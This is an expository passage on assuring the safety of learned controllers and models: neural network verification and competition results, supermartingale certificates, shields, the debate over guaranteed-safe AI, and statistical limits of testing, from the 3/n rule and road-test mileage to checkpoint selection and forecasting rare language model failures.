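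The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" is false and 0 if it is true. A network can start from 1 and subtract one such unit for every clause, so it outputs 1 only if all the clauses are true. Extra units exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Proving that the output always stays below 1 then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

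The worst case may not be typical. In 2025, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, included 100 such puzzles with up to 100 variables each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers solved all of them.

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one and only occasionally splits a ReLU into its two cases.

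Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes the speeds and courses of two aircraft and outputs advice, either a turn or "clear of conflict". They proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close enough and on a collision course.

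These proofs cover whole ranges of distances and speeds, so they are close to what a buyer would want to know. In the original work, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The networks are now a teaching example, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of the engineering software MATLAB how to verify them.

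### What verifiers can settle

The 2025 competition had 16 sets of questions in its main track and nine in an extended track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%. It proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082. The overall share is flattering, because 1,080 of the questions concern two sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The results vary widely between tasks:

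| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| Images, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Images, large network (VGG16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 100% |
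| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Indoor objects under camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 94 | 5 | 99% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters, but only five in eight about transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do. The difficulty also depends on the size of the input region, and in some of the questions about the large network, only one pixel could change.

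The shares also depend on how people chose the questions. The organisers of the transformer set removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample and images that a simple verifier could already handle. The 62.5% is therefore a success rate on moderately hard cases and not an estimate for ordinary images.

Many of the image proofs cover only a very small region of inputs. A typical one shows that the network's label for one photograph stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The two transformers label only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The proofs for indoor objects cover camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a warehouse robot's camera moves whenever the robot crosses a join in the floor.

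The robot's owner would prefer a proof that the robot brakes for every image with a person in its path, but nobody can specify those images in terms of pixels. One workaround is to attach an image generator to the front of the network. In two of the competition's tasks, the input is a handful of numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle or the position of an aircraft on a taxiway, plus a few numbers that vary the scene. The generator turns these into an image, and the verifier treats the generator and the network as one formula. α,β-CROWN settled all 81 questions of this kind, on combined networks of up to 68 million parameters. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce and no others, so they would not show that the robot brakes for a crouching person if the generator never draws one.

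### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can itself have bugs. One set of 50 questions in the competition tests for them by using only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the set, found counterexamples to all 50. The verifier NeuralSAT reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA reported 18.

Computers also introduce errors by rounding numbers as they calculate. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of a millionth. The false proofs by NeuralSAT and CORA earned points under the strict rule and penalties under the tolerant one. A proof about exact arithmetic may likewise fail for the rounded arithmetic on the robot's processor. Some verifiers account for rounding in their bounds, and an owner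 can also ask for a margin, such as a proof that *y* ≥ 0.001 when the property only requires *y* ≥ 0.

Another competitor, SobolBox, does not compute bounds. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and declares a property true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers, it declared 795 properties true under the strict scoring, but only 413 of these stood under the tolerant scoring. The other 382 had counterexamples that its sampling had missed.

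### From one decision to a whole run

A proof about braking force doesn't establish that the robot stops in time, because each decision changes the robot's speed and position, which change what it observes next. Reachability analysis follows this loop. It starts with a range of possible starting states, bounds the controller's actions over that range, uses a model of the robot to bound the next states, and repeats. If none of these ranges includes an unsafe state, no run from those starting states is unsafe during the steps analysed.

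The bounds can get looser at every step. Suppose the robot is a distance *x* from the middle of an aisle, with *x* between 0 and 1, and each step corrects half the distance. The true range halves each time. But a tool that bounds *x* and the correction *x*/2 separately computes a new range from 0 − 0.5 to 1 − 0, which is 1.5 times as wide as the old one. After ten steps, its range is about 58 units wide, while the true range is less than a thousandth of a unit. Practical tools therefore track how the quantities depend on one another, which takes more computation.

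*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a friendly competition for these tools, in which four tools took part on 12 tasks. In one task, a car with a learned cruise controller follows another car that suddenly slows down, and the tools have to determine whether the follower keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the follower's starting speed varies only between 30 and 30.2. In another task, a steered vehicle that starts in an area 0.05 units across has to reach a small target area within ten seconds.

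These controllers have at most hundreds of neurons, and the analysis covers seconds of operation. Sasaki and colleagues write that the very large networks used in many real applications still cannot be verified, and that reasoning about networks inside physical systems is a separate key challenge. Following the ranges step by step is unlikely to be practical for a robot that works ten-hour shifts.

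### Certificates without a time limit

A certificate can cover a run of any length if it includes a quantity that shows the robot is making progress. The ranking supermartingale for the corridor did this for a robot that only had to arrive. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extend the idea to a robot that has to arrive without passing through an unsafe state. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, assigns a number *V* to every state. For a guarantee of 99%, it has to meet four conditions:

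- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at most 1 at every possible starting state.
- *V* is at least 100 at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target where *V* is at most 100, the expected value of *V* after one step is lower than the current value by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory that is easiest to see as a fact about gambling. A gambler starts with one coin, never goes into debt, and plays games that are never in her favour. She stops if she reaches 100 coins. Let *q* be the probability that she ever does. Her expected holdings can't exceed the one coin she started with, and they are at least 100 × *q*, because with probability *q* she holds at least 100 coins and otherwise she holds no less than zero. So *q* is at most 1/100. In general, for a non-negative quantity *X* whose expected value never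 rises,

P(*X* ever reaches λ) ≤ E[*X*₀]/λ,

where *X*₀ is its starting value.

Suppose a run ends when the robot reaches the target or *V* reaches 100. The expected value of *V* never rises during the run, so *V* reaches 100 with probability at most 1%. Every unsafe state has a *V* of at least 100, so the probability that the robot enters one before reaching the target is also at most 1%. As with the ranking certificate, the steady fall in the expected value means that the run ends with probability 1. The robot therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 99%. For a guarantee of *p*, the threshold is 1/(1 − *p*) instead of 100.

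For example, put the delivery point at one end of a corridor and the open edge of a loading dock at the other, six cells away. The robot starts in the middle. At each step it moves one cell towards the delivery point with probability 0.9 and slips one cell back with probability 0.1. With *d* cells to go, let *V* = 5<sup>*d* − 3</sup>. This is 1 at the start, where *d* = 3, and 125 at the edge, where *d* = 6. After one step, the expected value is

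0.9 × *V*/5 + 0.1 × 5*V* = 0.68*V*,

a fall of 32%. The smallest fall is 0.0128, one cell from the delivery point, so ε can be 0.0128. All four conditions hold, and the robot delivers without going over the edge at least 99% of the time. The exact figure is about 99.86%, so the certificate is true but cautious.

The guarantee applies only until the robot reaches the target, so a robot that delivers its parcel and then drives off the dock still satisfies it. To cover what happens afterwards, the owner can use a stochastic barrier function, which has no target and requires only that the expected value of *V* never rises. This does not guarantee delivery, but by the same argument, the robot has at most a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state, however long it runs.

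### Learning the certificate

A person can guess *V* for the corridor, but for a robot with a neural-network policy, Žikelić and colleagues train a second network to represent *V*. A learner proposes a policy and a *V*, and a checker tests whether *V* meets the conditions. If it doesn't, the checker returns the states where it fails, the learner trains on them, and the loop repeats with a finer test. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because the guarantee depends only on the checker.

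There are infinitely many states, so the checker tests the condition on the expected fall only at the points of a grid, with a safety margin. The margin is calculated from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If *V* changes by at most 2 for every metre, a state one centimetre from a grid point has a *V* within 0.02 of that point's. The margin also allows for how much the policy and the robot's movement can change over the same distance. If the expected fall at a grid point exceeds the total margin, the condition holds for every state nearby. For the starting and unsafe states, the checker bounds *V* over whole cells using interval bound propagation.

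Žikelić and colleagues tried this on three simulated systems, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and a three-hour limit. They first trained each policy by ordinary reinforcement learning for 100 rounds, then ran the loop. In another experiment, they trained for only 20 rounds and ran the loop twice, once with the policy frozen and once with it free to change. The table gives the highest probability of safe arrival they could certify.

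| System | 100 rounds, policy free to change | 20 rounds, policy frozen | 20 rounds, policy free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system with limited controls | 93.3% | None | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | None | None |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | None | 80.9% |

None of these reaches 99%. A guarantee of 90.4% allows almost one failure in ten runs, which is far too many for a robot among people, although the true failure rate may be much lower. On the first system, the briefly trained policy got a better guarantee than the well-trained one, so the figures seem to reflect chance in the search as well as the quality of the policy.

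The frozen column matters most to an outside examiner, who can't retrain the policy. The method certified none of the three policies in that column. They had little training and may have been unsafe, but the search ran out of time, so the result doesn't establish that they were. Having the developer train the policy and the certificate together is more practical.

The checker also needs the equations of motion, the distribution of random disturbances and a limit on how fast the motion can change. As with the ranking certificate, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of this description.

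### The cost of a grid

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. A computer that tested a billion cells a second would finish the small grid in a hundred-thousandth of a second and the large one in about 3,000 years. Ten dimensions isn't many, since describing the positions and velocities of a robot and four people on a flat floor takes 20.

Verifiers like those in VNN-COMP can do better than a uniform grid because they subdivide only where their bounds are too loose. The 2025 competition included 12 questions about learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six dimensions, where the property had to hold over the entire state space. α,β-CROWN proved the property in half of them and refuted it in the rest. It also settled all 80 questions in a six-input set about the stability of a small drone. Those questions concerned Lyapunov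 functions, the counterpart of supermartingales for systems without randomness, which must decrease at every step and not just on average. Kaulen and colleagues report that these networks had between a few hundred and a few thousand parameters.

### Shields

The owner may not need to prove anything about the learned policy if the robot has a shield, a simple program that sits between the policy and the motors. The shield checks each action the policy proposes, lets through those it can prove safe, and replaces the rest with actions from a backup policy.

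Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and makes ten decisions a second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If it keeps its speed for one more decision, it covers 0.2 metres before it can begin to brake, so it needs 1.2 metres. If a person is standing 1.3 metres ahead, the shield allows the policy to keep its speed. At the next decision the person is 1.1 metres away, so the shield rejects that action and brakes, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the person.

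The proof is by induction. The shield allows an action only if the robot could still brake in time afterwards. So if braking would work now, it will also work at the next decision, whatever the policy proposes. If the robot starts in a position where braking works, it never hits a person who is standing still. The proof applies to policies of any size, including those that keep learning after release, so for this requirement it doesn't matter whether the policy has converged.

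The proof now depends on assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the measurement of distance. It doesn't apply if a wet floor halves the braking force. The shield also has to assume a limit on how fast people can approach, and even a stationary robot can't avoid contact with someone who runs into it. If a learned vision system measures the distance, the proof again depends on a learned component. A laser scanner that reports the nearest obstacle of any kind avoids this, but it makes the robot brake for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

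A shield blocks unsafe actions but doesn't make the policy useful. If the policy keeps steering the robot toward a shelf, the shield keeps stopping it, and the parcel never arrives. The owner could test how often the robot delivers and use the shield only for the safety property, since a failed delivery is far less serious than a collision.

Some shields for systems with random behaviour offer only statistical guarantees. Žikelić and colleagues point out that these allow a small chance of error at every step, and that these chances add up. If the permitted risk is one in 1,000 per decision and the system makes ten decisions a second, the total permitted risk reaches 100% after 100 seconds, and the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

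### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes extending this approach to far more capable systems, using a world model, a specification and a verifier. In the shield example, the world model is the set of assumptions about brakes and people, the specification is that the robot hits nobody, and the verifier carries out the induction.

Societies already hold critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore concludes that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. It also argues that systems with such guarantees could plausibly stay competitive with systems that lack them.

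In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects mainly to the world model. A proof deduces its conclusions from a complete set of fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even if they had one, a proof about a real situation would also need accurate data on the initial conditions. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of verification for AI have mostly dismissed them.

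Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Proving that a system will do no biological harm would require a model of how molecules act in the human body, and biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds is more favourable to using AI to write formally verified software, but argues that doing so is no substitute for making general AI systems safe, partly because developers who limited themselves to this use would lose out to those who didn't.

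Some supporters of verification accept most of Dickson's specific points but reject the conclusion. They concede that the rare use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. However, they expect the next decade to bring AI systems that are much better at mathematics, and more powerful adversaries, which would make guarantees more valuable. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce, but it can't establish physical facts such as the friction of a warehouse floor or the effects of an unknown molecule, so this reply doesn't answer Dickson's main objection.

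Another reply is that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify. Hardware engineers have broken a proof into parts and verified, in a seven-and-a-half-hour run, that a processor divides high-precision numbers correctly. But chip makers still rely on simulation to check complex designs as a whole, and a chip's environment is much simpler than a city.

A stronger defence is that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, without predicting what will. The shield's proof assumes only a braking force that the robot can always achieve. If the true force is higher, the robot stops earlier than necessary and the proof still holds. Measurements can support such a cautious limit without a complete theory of friction between tyres and concrete.

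A model can also be too cautious, however. If it allows people to appear anywhere at any moment, no moving robot is safe in it, and the verifier will reject them all. The approach therefore works where a model can include what really happens and still let a useful system pass. This is possible for stopping distances, but not for a rule such as "give no advice that leads to harm". The harm depends on what people do with the advice, and a model that allows for everything they might do would rule out almost all advice.

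As of 2026, published results on learned controllers resemble the stopping-distance example much more than the advice example. The tools that Sasaki and colleagues describe handle small networks controlling systems with known equations of motion, over short periods. VNN-COMP scheduled its 2026 round for July. In January, its organisers held a tutorial motivated partly by networks that let robots act on images and spoken or written instructions. These networks are far larger than the controllers in the closed-loop competition, and their specifications are harder to write.

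### Proofs about language

The sentence classifiers in the 2025 competition come from an attempt to apply such proofs to language. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could do harm.

A verifier needs a region of numbers, not a set of sentences, so the developers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For a sentence such as "Are you a robot?", they produced variants with the same meaning by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, and converted those too. The input region is the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property to verify is that a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, classifies every point in the box correctly.

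A proof of this property covers infinitely many points, but only for the small classifier. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot that writes the answer, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no actual sentence produces, so refuting the property doesn't always mean that a user could fool the classifier.

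Kaulen and colleagues note that verified classifiers of this kind could act as filters for larger language systems, much as a shield does for a robot. The filter would still need a fallback for cases without a proof, which are common. Although the developers had trained both classifiers specifically to resist errors inside such boxes, α,β-CROWN found a misclassified point in 647 of the 1,080 boxes.

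## Statistical guarantees from testing

A developer who cannot prove anything about a policy can still run it many times and count its failures. The count gives an upper bound on how often the policy fails, with some chance that the bound is wrong. Testing treats the policy as a black box, so it works for a large language model as well as for a network with 300 units, and it needs no equations for the system's surroundings.

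### What a clean record shows

Suppose a frozen policy fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A warehouse robot that fails to stop in 1% of encounters has a 37% chance of completing 100 encounters without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. If a robot completes 300 encounters without a failure, either its failure rate is below 1% or the tester has seen a result that had at most a 5% chance of occurring.

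For the general rule, set (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* = ln 20, which is very close to 3. After *n* clean trials, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

*p* < 3/*n*.

A robot with a failure rate of 3/*n* or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a robot that has passed is safe also depends on how many bad robots people submit for testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

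With no failures, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 6.9/*n*, so moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence reduces the error probability fifty-fold and takes only 2.3 times as many trials for the same limit. Lowering the limit itself by a factor of ten takes ten times as many trials. Failures during the test raise the 95% limit to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two. The robot that stopped in 998 of 1,000 trials has an observed failure rate of 0.2%, but at 95% confidence the tester can claim only that the true rate is below about 0.63%.

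Statistical guarantees from testing require that the policy stays the same throughout the test, that the trials are independent draws from the deployment distribution, and that the tester recognises every failure. A robot's thousand encounters with the same worker in the same aisle are not independent, and count as closer to one trial than a thousand. Recognising failures can take longer than running the trials, especially if a person has to read a language model's answers.

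### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a well-known requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement formally excludes software faults, and they think this exclusion is unreasonable. They calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That is right if each aircraft flies about ten hours a day, so the requirement is not absurdly strict.

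By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a policy's failure rate is below one per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give an even longer test time, 1,141,550 years with one unit or 114 years with 10,000 units. Their requirement is ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Their figure is the average time to a single failure, and they acknowledge that a test of this length is too short to give a reliable result. Showing with 95% confidence that one unit meets the requirement would take three times as long, about 3.4 million years, without any failure. They assume a constant failure rate,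 and a rate that varied during the flight would require still more testing.

Faster testing helps some systems because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet Butler and Finelli's requirement after an expected 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second gains nothing unless the test rig runs much faster than the aircraft.

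Testers usually repair the faults they find, so reliability improves during testing. Butler and Finelli examined whether a tester could extrapolate that improvement instead of measuring the final rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

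Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because testing reveals the frequent faults first and repairing the rarer ones that remain gains less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long failure-free run can rule this out. The problem is more serious for a learned policy, because retraining may change every parameter. Without an argument that the old policy's test results apply to the new one, the count of failure-free trials restarts from zero.

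### Road tests

Cars fail much more often than a billion-hour requirement allows, but *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that road tests still take too long. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support various claims about their death rate with 95% confidence. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

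| Claim about the death rate | Miles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower, with a 50% chance that the test detects this | 5 billion | 225 |
| The same, with an 80% chance | 11 billion | 518 |
| Lower than the human rate, if truly 5% lower, with an 80% chance | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 |

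The first figure again comes from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. The other figures also follow from the study's formulas, and are much larger because comparing two similar rates requires enough deaths to tell them apart. At five billion miles, a car 20% safer than a human would be expected to cause about 43 deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters for tests with zero to ten fatal crashes, for which the paper proposes another method. The objection has little effect on the five-billion-mile figure, because 43 deaths are enough for the approximation, and it doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which doesn't use the approximation.

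Most of Kalra and Paddock's assumptions make the tester's task easier. They treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also assume that the car does not change during testing and that all test miles are alike. They conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release through test driving alone and need other methods as well.

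Some cars have now driven these distances, but only after release. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* gives 271.3 million up to June. The second figure is close to the 275 million in the table, but that row requires zero deaths and uses a benchmark for all American roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its city driving with national averages. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles so far for a statistically significant result.

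The data are much stronger for common events. Over the 220 million miles, Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a difference of 47 crashes. This is the company's own comparison, but Clubic also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles.

Waymo's totals combine all the software versions that drove those miles. Separating the versions would leave too little data on each, so the totals are a better measure of the fleet's history than of its newest version. Waymo relies on a separate review before releasing a new version.

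### Small rates and heavy use

Certifying with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million actions takes about three million trials without a failure. At that failure rate, a system that takes 100 million actions a day would still fail about 100 times a day. In general, if a system completes *n* trials without a failure and is then used *N* times, the expected number of failures is at most 3*N*/*n*, with the same 95% confidence. To reduce that limit to one failure, the developer has to run three times as many trials as there will be uses.

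*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A thousand answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or three million failures a day at a billion daily queries. The true number may be far lower, but a test of that size cannot show it.

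How much this matters depends on how much harm one failure does. A hundred mistyped addresses a day may be acceptable, but a hundred leaked customer databases would not be.

### Testing until the result is good

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose the owner wants a failure rate below one in 1,000, and the tester plans 3,000 trials. The robot fails in one of them, so the tester runs new sets of 3,000 until one is clean, meaning it has no failures. If the robot's true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000, each set has a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean set is 51% after 14 attempts and approaches certainty as the attempts continue. A report of 3,000 clean trials would be accurate but would leave out the earlier sets.

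An *anytime-valid* test lets the tester look after every trial and stop whenever the evidence is sufficient. In one version, the tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the expected multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average. If the true rate is higher, the score shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the score of an unacceptable robot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore certify the robot as soon as the score reaches 20, however many trials that takes.

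A robot with no failures passes after about 3,330 trials, compared with 3,000 under the fixed plan. Each failure adds about 2,560 trials, but the tester can continue and keep all the data.

The tester has to choose the penalty for a failure before seeing the result of the trial. A poor choice can delay or prevent a certificate, but it can't raise the chance of a false one above 5%. A penalty of 0.1, for example, suits a robot that fails far less often than the requirement allows. A robot that fails once in 2,000 encounters meets the requirement, but with this penalty its score tends to shrink and it has only about a 50% chance of ever passing. With a penalty of 0.5 and a matching reward for successes, the same robot would pass after roughly 20,000 trials.

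### Picking the best checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of a policy, called checkpoints. Suppose they test 20 checkpoints, all unacceptable, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The developers then release a checkpoint that passed, with a certificate that appears to have a 5% error probability.

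A simple correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of checkpoints. Each of the 20 then has to pass at 0.25%, and the chance that any unacceptable one passes is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the developers test them all on the same cases. The limit after *n* clean trials becomes ln(400)/*n*, or about 6/*n*, so each checkpoint needs twice as many trials as it would without the correction. Correcting for 1,000 checkpoints takes only 3.3 times as many, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints.

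Alternatively, the developers can use one set of trials to choose a checkpoint and a fresh set to certify it. They run the second test on only one policy, so the ordinary 3/*n* rule applies. If that policy fails and they test another, they are choosing among checkpoints again and need the correction.

The count has to cover every version that was put through the certifying test, even those the developers discarded. A team that adjusts its training after each disappointing result can easily miscount, because it may not think of this as choosing among 20 policies. Certifying one checkpoint and releasing an adjacent one is also unsafe, because a single update can change what a policy does, as it did in the Atari experiments.

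### Using earlier evidence

A developer usually knows something about a policy before testing it. The policy may have passed simulations, and its design may resemble earlier ones that worked. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results by starting from a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test.

In Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, a particular kind of prior acts like *b* extra hours of failure-free running. After *t*₀ clean hours, the probability of another *t* clean hours is then

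(*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*).

An observer with no prior evidence has *b* = 0. Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ then gives a probability of one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

Suppose an observer believes before testing that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. A failure-free test of 1,000 hours raises that figure only to 1,001,000 hours. Almost all the final confidence comes from the prior belief, so that belief needs strong evidence of its own.

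A developer's record is often too short to justify high confidence in its next system. If the developer has built *n* successful systems and no failures, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the developer's methods, the probability that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

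Conservative Bayesian inference requires the developer to defend only one limited belief instead of a complete prior, and the calculation assumes the worst prior that agrees with that belief. Suppose simulation and engineering reviews justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, the car either has exactly a tenth of the human rate, with probability 90%, or is barely worse than a human, with probability 10%. Miles driven without a death make the first possibility more likely. About 76 million of them raise the confidence that the car is no worse than a human to 95%, compared with 275 million under Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

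If the developer starts with 50% confidence, the same calculation requires 300 million miles, more than with no prior. The method can therefore save a lot of testing, but only when the earlier evidence is good.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who helped redo Kalra and Paddock's calculation defends this use of prior evidence as more realistic. The researcher argues that nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives, so the question is how much confidence the driving adds. The researcher accepts that assumptions such as an unchanging environment are usually wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails even under these ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

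### Combining several policies

Another way to reduce testing is to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose three programs vote on every action, and each errs on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more err together on only about three inputs in a trillion. The developer could then test each program separately to the one-in-a-million standard and calculate the error rate of the combined system.

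Butler and Finelli reject this calculation because they find no good grounds for assuming independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and their errors coincided far more often than they would have if the versions failed independently. To show that coinciding errors are rare enough, a tester would have to run the combined system for as long as a single program with the same requirement.

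Programs whose authors never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. For three robots trained on the same recordings, hard inputs probably include everything missing from the recordings, such as crouching workers.

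### Steering simulation towards failures

A developer who knows which situations cause trouble can use importance sampling. The simulator produces those situations more often than they occur in use, and the developer corrects for this by weighting each simulated case by its probability in use divided by its probability in the simulator.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a crouching worker, and the robot fails to stop in a tenth of those, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If half of the simulated encounters involve a crouching worker, the developer gives each of that half a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000. In 1,000 runs, about 500 involve a crouching worker, and the robot fails to stop in about 50 of them. The estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/5,000)/1,000, which is one in 100,000. With 50 failures, the estimate has a typical error of about 14%, and ordinary testing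 would need about five million encounters to be as accurate.

This calculation assumes that the simulated robot fails when the real one would. The developer also has to know how often people crouch. If the true frequency is one encounter in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

The method can also miss a type of failure that the developer did not expect. If the robot ignores people in reflective jackets, who appear in one encounter in 100,000, the 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none. The estimate will look precise but omit half or more of the true risk, and the developer will not be able to tell from the results. To certify the policy, the developer needs a reason to believe that the simulator covers every important way to fail, and successful runs do not provide one.

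### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one next time. They call the chance of the unwanted answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Two queries that both passed a test can have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred, a difference that a count of failures does not capture.

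Jones and colleagues estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, the highest scores should under certain conditions rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

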